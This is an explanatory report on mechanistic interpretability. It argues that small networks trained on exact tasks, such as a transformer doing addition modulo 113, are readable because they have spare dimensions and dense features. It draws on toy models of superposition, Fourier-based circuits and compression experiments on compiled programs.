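# Low superposition pressure as an explanation for why small algorithmic networks are readable

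## What is superposition, and what pushes a network into it?

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that some features overlap. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a trained network's weights and internal activity what algorithm it runs, have explained some small networks almost completely. These networks have at most a few hundred thousand parameters and are trained only on a task with an exact rule, such as sorting a list or adding two numbers modulo a prime (clock arithmetic with a prime number of hours). Nobody has explained a language model nearly as completely. One proposed reason is that a small algorithmic network has more dimensions than its task needs, so its features need not overlap.

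### Features, dimensions and neurons

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations. A list of 128 activations describes a point in a space with 128 independent directions, or dimensions.

A feature is a quantity that the network represents and uses, such as the presence of a floppy ear in a photograph or whether a passage is in French. Researchers disagree about which quantities count as features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the last, though they concede that it is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units of representation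 that do not decompose into simpler independent factors.

Most work in the field assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, in which the value fᵢ of feature i scales its direction wᵢ. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, vectors that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Some representations don't fit the assumption. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites language-model representations of days and months that form circles in two-dimensional planes. Any comparison of the number of features with the number of dimensions depends on whether such a circle counts as one feature or two.

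A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer whose architecture treats its coordinates separately, usually by applying a nonlinear function to each one. The most common such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a polysemantic neuron that fires for pictures of cats and pictures of cars.

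Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many of the small algorithmic networks, also have a residual stream, a vector at each input position that every layer reads from and adds to. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traces features that earlier layers write into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read out. In theory the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively attributes this to a detail of Adam, the algorithm that trained the models. Either way, researchers looking for features in the residual stream have to search for directions and cannot just examine the coordinates one by one.

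### What overlap costs

A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If feature directions are perpendicular, a readout along one of them picks up only that feature. Otherwise, the readout also picks up a share of every other active feature whose direction overlaps the one being read, an error called interference.

Some interference is unavoidable once features outnumber dimensions. By a classical result that Shi and colleagues restate, d unit vectors in m dimensions have a total squared overlap of at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair in both orders. This minimum is 7.5 for five vectors in a plane and zero when d = m.

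Features can overlap very little in a high-dimensional space, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer could in principle give thousands of features a direction each and keep every pairwise overlap small. The features may still be impossible to recover when many are active together, because the small errors add up.

When features line up with neurons, a reader can list the network's features by listing its neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition removes this shortcut and makes even comparing two activation vectors risky, since unrelated features that share dimensions can look similar. Superposition also creates spurious connections in the weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections a central issue for anyone who wants to move from explaining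 a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the model in general.

### The toy model

To see when overlap arises, Elhage and colleagues built very small networks and fed them features of their own invention, so that they knew the right answer in advance. The input f is a list of d feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than d, and then tries to restore it:

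h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. The matrix WᵀW contains every dot product between them. Its diagonal entries give how strongly each feature contributes to its own reconstruction, and the other entries give how much one feature leaks into another. The bias b is a learned constant for each output, and a negative bias cancels small leaks. Training minimises the weighted squared error Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

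A network trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions stores more of them as they become sparser. When the features are dense, meaning active on most or all inputs, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores the four most important as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and with 80 in 20, go through a similar progression, in which the less important features start sharing dimensions before the most important ones do.

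The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the loss takes roughly the form

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. Representing another feature lowers the first sum, and letting it overlap with others raises the second. In a purely linear network the second effect always wins once the dimensions are full, so the best solution keeps the m most important features and discards the rest, at any level of sparsity.

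With the ReLU restored, an input with one active feature leaks a negative value into the output of any feature pointing the opposite way, and the ReLU turns that value into zero. Negative overlap therefore adds no loss on such inputs, which explains why opposite pairs appear first. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart, leak about 0.31 of their value into each other with a positive sign, and the network learns a negative bias to suppress this. Sparsity matters because it sets how often inputs have only one active feature. As S approaches 1, nearly every input has one active feature or none, so inputs with several active features contribute little to the total loss.

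Elhage and colleagues also measure what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. The fraction is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair, and 2/5 for each of five features arranged in a pentagon. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per stored feature falls unevenly as sparsity rises, with a plateau at 1 and then another, over a wide range of sparsities, at 1/2.

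The jumps are clearest in the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. The researchers held the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, varied the probability of activation from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. The resulting phase diagram, which maps the outcome at each setting, has three regions: the network ignores the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features in opposite directions. Calculating each arrangement's loss directly produces the same three regions, and the best arrangement switches abruptly at the boundaries. The region where both features are stored exists only where features are sparse.

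The need for sparsity is better supported than the exact boundaries in the diagrams. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, replicated the diagrams for a comment published with the paper and found that they look quite different under other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version without biases exactly and found a further region, where both features are important and neither is sparse. There, the network can point the two features in nearly the *same* direction and store a blend of them.

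Elhage and colleagues also trained a variant with a ReLU on the compressed layer, which makes that layer's coordinates neurons. These networks had ten features and five neurons. When features were active about half the time or more, every neuron was monosemantic. When they were active on 5 to 8% of inputs, the five neurons together represented eight features, and all five were polysemantic. At frequencies in between, the same network contained both kinds of neuron.

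### Two features in one dimension, by hand

Shi and colleagues work through a version of the two-feature case, which is small enough to check by hand. A network can store two non-negative features as a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, then read the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

Suppose only the first feature is active, with value 0.7. Then h = 0.7, and the readouts are 0.7 and 0. If only the second is active, with value 0.4, then h = −0.4, and the readouts are 0 and 0.4. If neither is active, both readouts are 0. The readouts are correct in all three cases. But if both features are active, with values 0.7 and 0.4, then h = 0.3, and the readouts are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. An input with only the first feature active, at 0.3, gives the same h, so the two inputs can't be distinguished using h.

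So the readout fails only when both features are active. If each is active independently with probability p, the readout fails on a fraction p² of inputs, which is 1 in 10,000 at p = 0.01. At p = 1, both features are always present and only their sizes vary, so it fails on every input. If the features are not independent, the failure rate can range from 0, when they never occur together, to p, when they always do.

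A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, does much worse on sparse features. Half of the variation in h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, so the best linear estimate of either feature explains exactly half of that feature's variance. Greater sparsity does not help, and weighting the two features differently in h increases the share of variance explained for one only by reducing it equally for the other.

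For features that are simply on or off, Shi and colleagues derive the error in closed form. They compare the shared code with a dedicated one that stores the first feature perfectly and always reports the second as absent. Their formulas give these values:

| Activation probability p | Inputs on which the shared code fails | Variance explained per feature, ReLU readout | Variance explained per feature, best linear readout | Total squared error, shared code | Total squared error, dedicated code |
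|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 99% | 50% | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 89% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 57% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At p = 0.01, sharing cuts the total error fiftyfold compared with the dedicated code. By p = 0.5, that advantage is gone and the ReLU readout explains none of the variance.

### Superposition pressure

A network gains from letting features overlap only when it has too few dimensions for all the features that would be useful to it and those features are sparse. When the features are dense, the toy networks that are short of dimensions leave some out or blend them. A network with enough dimensions doesn't need overlap, however sparse its features are, because every feature can have a direction perpendicular to all the others. In this report, "superposition pressure" means how much a network would gain by letting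 features overlap, given its number of features per dimension and how sparse those features are.

The closest formal concept to superposition pressure is what Shi and colleagues call the superposition benefit. For given feature statistics and a given kind of readout, a code's benefit is the smallest reconstruction error that any code with perpendicular feature directions can achieve at the same width, minus the smallest error achievable with the code itself. A positive benefit means that overlap helps. Pressure is a property of the network's situation rather than of a particular code, and it is high when some overlapping code would have a large benefit.

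The table's last two columns only approximate this quantity, as noted in the survey, because neither uses the best possible readout. For example, the dedicated code would do better if it reported the second feature's average value instead of zero. The correction is small at p = 0.01, where the benefit is about 0.0097 with the best possible readout on each side, compared with 0.0098 from the table.

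A companion measure, the packing degree, is the number of overlapping features per dimension that a readout can recover to a chosen accuracy. For the two-feature code, it is 2 when features are sparse and the readout can use a ReLU, but 0 when the readout must be linear and explain more than half the variance. Because the result depends on the readout, a failed linear probe does not show that a feature is absent.

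Suppose now that a network has at least as many dimensions as features. A perpendicular code then restores every feature without error, and since no code can improve on zero error, the superposition benefit cannot be positive. The proposed explanation for why small algorithmic networks are readable applies this to them in three steps:

1. The task needs only a few features.
2. The network has at least that many dimensions in which to put them.
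3. Nothing therefore forces the features to overlap, and a researcher can find and separate them one at a time.

The first step depends on what counts as a feature, and the second on where one counts dimensions, since a transformer's residual stream and neuron layers can differ in width. The argument depends most on the third step. Zero pressure removes the benefit of overlap but doesn't prevent it. If the readout can use different directions from those used for storage, features stored along directions that are linearly independent but not perpendicular can still be recovered perfectly. Perpendicular features can also lie at an angle to the neurons, which makes the neurons polysemantic without any superposition. Finally, the toy model only stores features and reads them back, while a network that adds numbers has to compute new features from old ones, which can require more width than storing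 them.

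## How much spare room does a modular addition network have?

Counting a network's spare dimensions requires knowing which directions it uses. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) identifies these directions for a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113.

The network reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. The answer with the highest score is its output. Its residual stream is 128 wide. Four attention heads, which move information between positions, feed a layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and the whole network has about 227,000 parameters. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, but its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They set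 out to explain this late jump, which researchers call grokking.

### The algorithm

At frequency k, the number a can be represented as a clock hand turned through ka/113 of a full circle. The hand's position is given by cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113. Modulo 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k give the same waves up to a sign. The trained embedding, the table that turns each input number into a vector, has noticeable weight at only six of them. The later parts of the network use five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

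Adding two numbers now means adding two angles, and school trigonometry says how:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

The right-hand sides contain products of a wave in a and a wave in b, so the network has to multiply. Attention does some of the multiplication. Each head collects information from a and b in proportions that depend on the input, and in this network each head's proportions follow a wave of a single frequency. In two of the heads, the information collected also has mainly that frequency (35 in one, 52 in the other), so the head's output contains the required products. The other two heads both follow frequency 42 but with opposite signs, so their variations cancel and together they only make the embedded waves larger. Most of the multiplication at the other three frequencies must therefore happen in the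 neurons.

A neuron can't multiply two inputs directly, but it can add them and bend the result. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, show how this works for neurons that square their input, for which the algebra is exact. Suppose a neuron adds cos(wa − φ) to cos(wb − φ), where the phase φ differs from neuron to neuron. Its squared sum is

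4cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos²(w(a + b)/2 − φ).

Because cos²x = (1 + cos 2x)/2, the second factor contains cos(w(a + b) − 2φ), a wave in the sum a + b. It also contains a constant that the network has no use for. Now take N such neurons, spread their phases evenly around the circle, and connect each to answer c with weight cos(wc − 2φ). With five or more neurons the unwanted terms cancel, leaving

N · cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

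The last factor is largest when c is the right answer. ReLU neurons do nearly the same thing. When Pearce and colleagues gave a network with five ReLU neurons the circular embedding and trained only its other weights, it learned to add modulo 67 without a mistake.

One frequency would be enough if the network could tell a score of 1 from a score of 0.998. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of the clock. Adding other frequencies fixes this, since their waves all peak at the right answer and mostly disagree elsewhere. These are the scores if all five frequencies count equally:

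| Distance of c from a + b | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

(Nanda and colleagues print −0.56 for the last frequency at a distance of 16, but the formula gives −0.65.) No wrong answer scores higher than the ones 16 away, so the right answer scores far above all the others. The trained network does not weight these five waves exactly equally, but a weighted sum of them explains 95% of the variance in its logits.

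The researchers also tested the account by intervening on the network. When they kept only the neuron activity along the ten directions for the five sines and five cosines, the loss halved, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. When they removed those ten directions and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

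### The dimension budget

Five frequencies need five sines and five cosines, or ten directions, and the residual stream has 128. The count is harder at the equals sign, where the stream has to carry information about both inputs and any products the heads have computed. A deliberately generous count allows every combination of the waves up to products of two, within each frequency. That gives twelve per frequency, not counting constants, or 60 in all.

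| Where | Dimensions available | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at a or at b | 128 | 10 |
| Residual stream at the equals sign, after attention | 128 | 60 at the very most |
| Neuron layer, as read by the output weights | 512 | 10 |

The last row comes from a direct measurement. The matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits could have had up to 113 independent directions, but Nanda and colleagues found that ten account for nearly all of it. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

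The network also has plenty of neurons, with about a hundred per frequency, while the construction with squares needs five. The minimum for trained ReLU networks is unknown. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove how many frequencies suffice, but do not establish how many neurons each one needs.

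Other networks trained on this task use more or fewer than ten directions. Four more that Nanda and colleagues trained from different random starting points used three or four key frequencies. Across a wider set of runs, with other moduli, amounts of data and depths, the number ranged from two to five. It reached nine in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so encourages redundancy. Even nine frequencies need only 18 directions, and all 56 would need 112, still fewer than the 128 available.

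The number of frequencies needed also grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues consider a network that adds up equally weighted waves at randomly chosen frequencies. By their formula, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of 10,000, eight are enough. In the networks they trained, across moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies also grew logarithmically.

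But McCracken and colleagues also describe networks that use far more frequencies than this. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which receives each number as a list of zeros with a single 1, uses every available frequency. Adding either another layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful, and they say they do not know why. So modular addition can be done with few features, but whether training finds such a solution depends on the architecture. It does in the architecture that Nanda and colleagues studied.

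Some readable networks have far fewer than a hundred neurons per frequency. Pearce and colleagues started from a network with only 24 neurons, trained to add modulo 67. It uses four frequencies, with an average of six neurons per frequency. Four frequencies need eight directions, so the neuron layer has three times as many dimensions as it needs, compared with more than fifty times in the larger network. The researchers could still sort the neurons by frequency and recognise in each group the pattern they had found in the five-neuron network.

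### What the neurons look like

Although the network has 512 neurons for only ten waves, most neurons combine waves of a single frequency rather than each representing one wave. Nanda and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation from the waves of a single frequency and their products, and this explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). Those 433 fall into five groups, one per key frequency. The group for frequency 14 has 44 neurons, and the other four average 97.

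Each neuron in a group responds to a mixture of the waves in a and in b at that group's frequency. No single neuron gives the value of cos(w₁₄(a + b)), so recovering it takes a weighted sum over the group. The neurons are readable because one formula describes all of them, up to a phase and a scale, and because their connections to the output follow the same frequency. In the output weights of the 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group, the only sizeable components are the sine and cosine for that frequency. Replacing all 433 activations with the values their formulas predicted raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

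That leaves 79 neurons that no single frequency explains so well. They do not seem to implement a second algorithm. In a stricter test, replacing the whole layer's activity with only its waves in a + b at the key frequencies *reduced* the loss by 77%.

A researcher who examined the neurons one at a time, without knowing about the waves, might well call them polysemantic. Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the modular addition study, describes a similar case in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024). To multiply two numbers x and y, a layer of ReLU neurons can approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. Some neurons will then fire when x is large and also when y is large, as if responding to two unrelated things, but the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the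 general point that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause.

Later studies revised the account of these neurons in ways that affect the budget. McCracken and colleagues found that the input to a first-layer neuron's ReLU is simpler than Nanda and colleagues' formulas suggest. It is close to one wave in a plus one wave in b at the same frequency, as in Pearce and colleagues' construction, and products of the two waves appear only after the ReLU.

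Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then asked what shape a group of neurons traces out as a and b vary. They prove that, if the neurons have this simple form, the group's inputs form either a disc or a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They form a disc, which lies in a plane, if each neuron has the same phase for a as for b, and a torus in four dimensions if the two phases are unrelated. The team checked this on hundreds of trained networks that add modulo 59, each with 1,024 neurons per layer. In the representative transformers whose neuron groups they plotted, two dimensions captured more than 99% of a group's variation. Networks that received the embeddings of a and b side by side, instead of added together, formed the torus and needed four dimensions.

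Researchers therefore disagree about where the multiplication takes place. In the version of the algorithm called the Clock, attention computes the sum's angle before the neurons receive it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that this is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training, and they found the disc even in a network that earlier researchers had classified as a Clock. Their view is in tension with the products that Nanda and colleagues found in two heads, though those heads covered only two of the five frequencies. The amount of spare room hardly depends on who is right, because five groups of neurons need ten dimensions out of 512 at two per frequency, and 20 at four.

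McCracken and colleagues also report that in narrower networks, many neurons respond to a second frequency besides their main one. As the researchers widened the layers, these secondary frequencies faded and a single wave fitted the neurons better. One would expect this if spare room keeps each neuron to one frequency. But wider layers also have more parameters and train differently, so the networks differed in more than spare room. And at excessive widths, a few neurons picked up a half-integer frequency that earlier theories had ruled out.

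### Always on

Superposition helps only when features are sparse, and the waves are about as dense as a feature can be. The cosine of 2πka/113 is zero only when 4ka is an odd multiple of 113, which is impossible for a whole number a because 4ka is even and any odd multiple of 113 is odd. The sine is zero only when 113 divides 2ka, and since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this happens only at a = 0. So the five cosines are active on all 113 inputs and the five sines on 112.

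Few of these values are close to zero. At any frequency, the cosine is between -0.1 and 0.1 for only eight of the 113 numbers.

The code that stored two features as opposites in one number failed whenever both were active, and waves would be active together on almost every input. The code also requires that neither feature is ever negative, but waves take both positive and negative values, so each one already uses both halves of its direction. The toy models suggest that if this network were short of dimensions, it would do better to drop a frequency than to make two of them share dimensions.

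### Are the features waves or numbers?

This assumes that the waves are the features. The features could instead be the numbers themselves, with one for "the first input is 0", another for "the first input is 1", and so on up to 112. The network's behaviour doesn't rule this out, and it would give a very different answer about how much spare room the network has.

Exactly one of these 113 features is active at the position of a on each input, so each feature is zero more than 99% of the time. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks pack features most tightly when the features are this sparse. The embedding places all 113 features in a space of about ten dimensions, or about eleven features per dimension.

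The embeddings overlap heavily. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the overlap between the embeddings of two numbers is the total in the table above for the distance between them, divided by five. The embeddings of 0 and 16, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.52. By the classical bound on overlaps, 113 unit vectors in ten dimensions have a total squared overlap of at least 113 × 103/10, or about 1,164. Equally weighted waves reach this minimum exactly, so no other packing could do better. Someone who had only the 113 embedding vectors and didn't know the algorithm could reasonably take them for a textbook case of superposition.

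| What counts as a feature | Number of features | Active on a given input | Directions used | Features per direction used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wave (one sine or cosine) | 10 | 10 (5 if a = 0) | 10 | 1 |
| A circle (one frequency) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| A number | 113 | 1 | 10 | 11.3 |

The definition of superposition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* compares the number of features with the number of dimensions a layer has, not the number it uses. By this definition, even the 113 input numbers fit in the 128 dimensions at the position of a. They would not fit at the equals sign, where 113 possibilities for each of the two inputs make 226. The network could have given every number its own perpendicular direction in the embedding, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain why training led it to use about ten directions instead.

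*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) also reports that, on the output side, networks trained on modular addition arrange the answers in circles. Trained classifiers commonly show neural collapse instead, in which the classes end up equally far apart. This takes P − 1 dimensions for P classes, or 112 for addition modulo 113. Equal spacing would suit unrelated labels, but these labels have an order that wraps around, and a circle preserves it.

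This also explains why the overlaps do no harm. The overlap between two numbers depends only on their difference, which is the information the network needs to compare a + b with each possible answer. If the numbers were unrelated features, an overlap of 0.52 between 0 and 16 would be a serious error.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) offers a more formal way to choose. It allows a feature to have several dimensions, and calls it reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude split in the first way. A code with a separate direction for each breed of dog, or an embedding with one for each number, would split in the second. A circle can't be split in either way, because its sine and cosine depend on each other and are nearly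 always both active. By this definition, each frequency is one two-dimensional feature, and the network has five features.

The definition leaves the number of features open. Because 113 is prime, the position of the hand on one clock fixes its position on the other four, so the circles are not independent of one another either. A strict reader might merge all five into a single ten-dimensional feature. Whether the count is ten, five or one, it is far below 128. Engels and colleagues also restate the superposition hypothesis for features of this kind, proposing that a model stores many more of them than it has dimensions, in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and that each is sparse. The modular addition network has fewer features than dimensions, and its features are not sparse.

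Olah (2023) distinguishes composition from superposition in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, and the distinction helps explain how ten directions can hold 113 numbers without superposition. A network that represents coloured shapes could give each pair, such as "red circle", its own neuron. With composition, it could instead have some neurons for colours and others for shapes, and represent a red circle by activating one of each. Superposition saves neurons in a different way, by letting unrelated features share them. The two compete, because features that combine freely leave no unused patterns of activity in which to store anything else.

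Each number in the modular addition network is a particular combination of five angles, much as each coloured shape is a combination of a colour and a shape. The five angles can't combine freely as colours and shapes can, so only 113 of the 113⁵ combinations occur. By Olah's argument, the unused combinations leave room for a network to store something else, but this network has nothing else to store.

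The experiments also support treating the waves as the features. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raises the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency does no harm. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The waves fit this definition only roughly. In the networks without a trainable embedding, which use every frequency, each neuron specialises in a frequency rather than a number, but it has its own phase and so does not correspond to a pure sine or cosine.

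The choice affects automatic feature counts. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many dimensions a layer's features would need without interference, and diagnoses superposition if the estimate exceeds the layer's actual dimension. One can also track this comparison through grokking. The estimate relies on a sparse autoencoder, a wider network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Engels and colleagues argue that training an autoencoder to use few directions at a time discourages it from describing a circle with a sine and a cosine, because both would be active almost all the time. It is more likely to learn many directions spread around the circle, each for a small arc. These directions resemble numbers more than waves, so an automatic count could be high even in a network whose algorithm uses only ten directions.

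### Who says that spare room is the reason?

Chan gives the clearest statement of the argument, for neural networks in general. He imagines a model 10,000 dimensions wide in a world with ten million features. If the model represents only ten of them, a researcher can hope to find a linear transformation that recovers all ten from its activations. But a million features would outnumber the dimensions, so no rotation of the activations could separate them.

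This is close to the proposed explanation, but weaker in two respects. Chan says that one might hope to find the transformation, not that finding it is easy, and he does not use modular addition as an example. He also does not claim that neurons will be monosemantic, and much of the post describes ways they can be polysemantic without superposition. When he wrote it, he had no concrete demonstration of such polysemanticity in a real model, and he thought superposition probably caused a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

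Elhage and colleagues ask why some models and tasks have many neurons that each respond to a single feature, while others have almost none. Their answer is that features overlap only when they are sparse and the network has too few dimensions to represent each one separately. This implies that a network with spare dimensions should be easier to read. But they studied toy networks with artificial features, not networks trained on arithmetic.

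Nanda and colleagues do not mention spare dimensions when they explain why they expect larger models to be harder to interpret. They point out that their network solves one simple task with a single circuit, while larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and that analyzing even this network took a great deal of manual work. Pearce and colleagues likewise recommend studying simpler models with fewer components. A network with one task and one circuit would be simple in this way at any width, and the modular addition network has both this simplicity and 118 unused dimensions.

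## What happens when the spare room is removed?

If spare dimensions make the modular addition network readable, removing them should change the network. Its features might start to overlap, as sparse features do in the toy models. It might instead drop some features, find a way to do the task with fewer dimensions, or fail. Researchers have reduced the spare dimensions by narrowing networks and by training one network on several tasks. They have also kept the width fixed and tracked how the number of dimensions a network needs changes during training.

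### Counting features that nobody has identified

Elhage and colleagues knew the features of their toy networks because they had invented them, and Nanda and colleagues found theirs by taking a whole network apart. For networks that nobody has explained, Leonard Bereska and colleagues propose an estimate in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, add up how strongly each of its directions is active over many inputs, and divide by the total for all directions. This gives pᵢ, direction i's share of the layer's activity. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

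F = exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Dividing by the number of neurons N gives ψ = F/N, and the team diagnoses superposition when ψ is above 1.

Suppose that a layer has three neurons and that the autoencoder finds four directions in use. The result depends on how evenly the four share the activity:

| Shares of total activity | Entropy H | Effective features F | ψ for N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.0 | 1.33 |
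| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 0.39 |

Four directions can't all be perpendicular in three dimensions, so some overlap in every row, but ψ exceeds 1 only in the first. A value below 1 means the layer has enough room for the features that account for most of its activity. Rarer or weaker features may still overlap.

The estimate can also be too high. The autoencoder can't give a direction a negative weight, so it needs two opposite directions to describe a wave that takes both positive and negative values. It could count the ten waves of the modular addition network as 20 features, even though they fit in ten perpendicular dimensions.

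To test the estimate, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five neurons, at sparsities from nearly 0 to nearly 1. They calculated ψ from the weights, where the feature directions are visible, and again from the activity of autoencoders trained only on the activations. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94, so the estimate puts networks in roughly the right order. But the correlation would be just as high if every count were double the true value.

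The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In networks with 64 hidden neurons, the count levelled off as the autoencoder grew if training penalised activity strongly enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer pieces. The team therefore recommends using F to compare networks under identical settings rather than reading it as a literal number of features.

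### Squeezing compiled programs

Researchers who already know a network's features can remove dimensions and see which features degrade. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made this possible with a compiler that turns short, human-readable programs into transformer weights. The compiler gives each program variable its own set of dimensions in the residual stream, perpendicular to the others, so no variables overlap before any dimensions are removed.

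Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program that reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the inputs, and two hold computed values: whether the current letter is x, and the running fraction. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions whenever a layer writes to it, and expands it again whenever a layer reads from it. Six dimensions worked about as well as 14, but performance suffered with fewer than six.

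In a version with eight dimensions, the matrix had discarded the indicators for the letters a, b and c, which the program does not need. The most important variables had largely separate dimensions, though the two that both mark the letter x shared some of their space, since they carry nearly the same information. The indicators for position in the string overlapped, but only one of them is on at a time, so they are sparse and never interfere in use. This is much what the toy models would predict.

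A second program, which sorts a list of numbers, switched to an encoding with fewer features when it was short of room, which the toy models can't do. The compressed version was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original program records the position each number should move to as a set of on-off indicators, one per position, while the compressed version used one dimension whose value gives the position. The modular addition network similarly uses a few waves instead of an indicator for every number.

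Bereska and colleagues later repeated the compression with a program that reverses a list and one that sorts it. Both handle lists of up to five numbers, each from 1 to 5. They added a ReLU to the compression step so that small amounts of interference could cancel, as in the toy models. They also trained transformers of the same shape from scratch.

The compiled reversal program has 45 dimensions (N) but only about 12 effective features (F), so ψ starts at about 0.3. As the researchers removed dimensions, ψ rose towards 1. Once about 12 dimensions were left, removing more made F fall along with N, and the models soon stopped working. ψ never went clearly above 1. The sorting program behaved the same way, with about ten effective features, and transformers trained from scratch on the two tasks had the same numbers of effective features as the compiled programs.

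The researchers think the features probably aren't sparse. Reversing or sorting a list takes the same steps on every input, so the features are regularly active together and would constantly interfere with each other if they overlapped. The researchers describe all the paper's applications of the measure as preliminary and exploratory.

The explanation fits the compiled programs only partly. A compiled variable with five possible values consists of five indicators, so "the number at this position is 3" is active at about one position in five, which is much sparser than a wave that is always active. In one of the toy networks, two dimensions already held four features when each feature was active 20% of the time. Indicators for different values of the same variable are also never active at the same time, which should make it even easier for them to share dimensions.

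The method may have hidden some overlap, because the team measured only compressed models with perfect accuracy. Superposition usually represents more features by allowing a few errors, as the two-feature code does, and a model with such errors would have been excluded from the sample. Overlap among weakly active features can also leave ψ below 1, as the table above shows.

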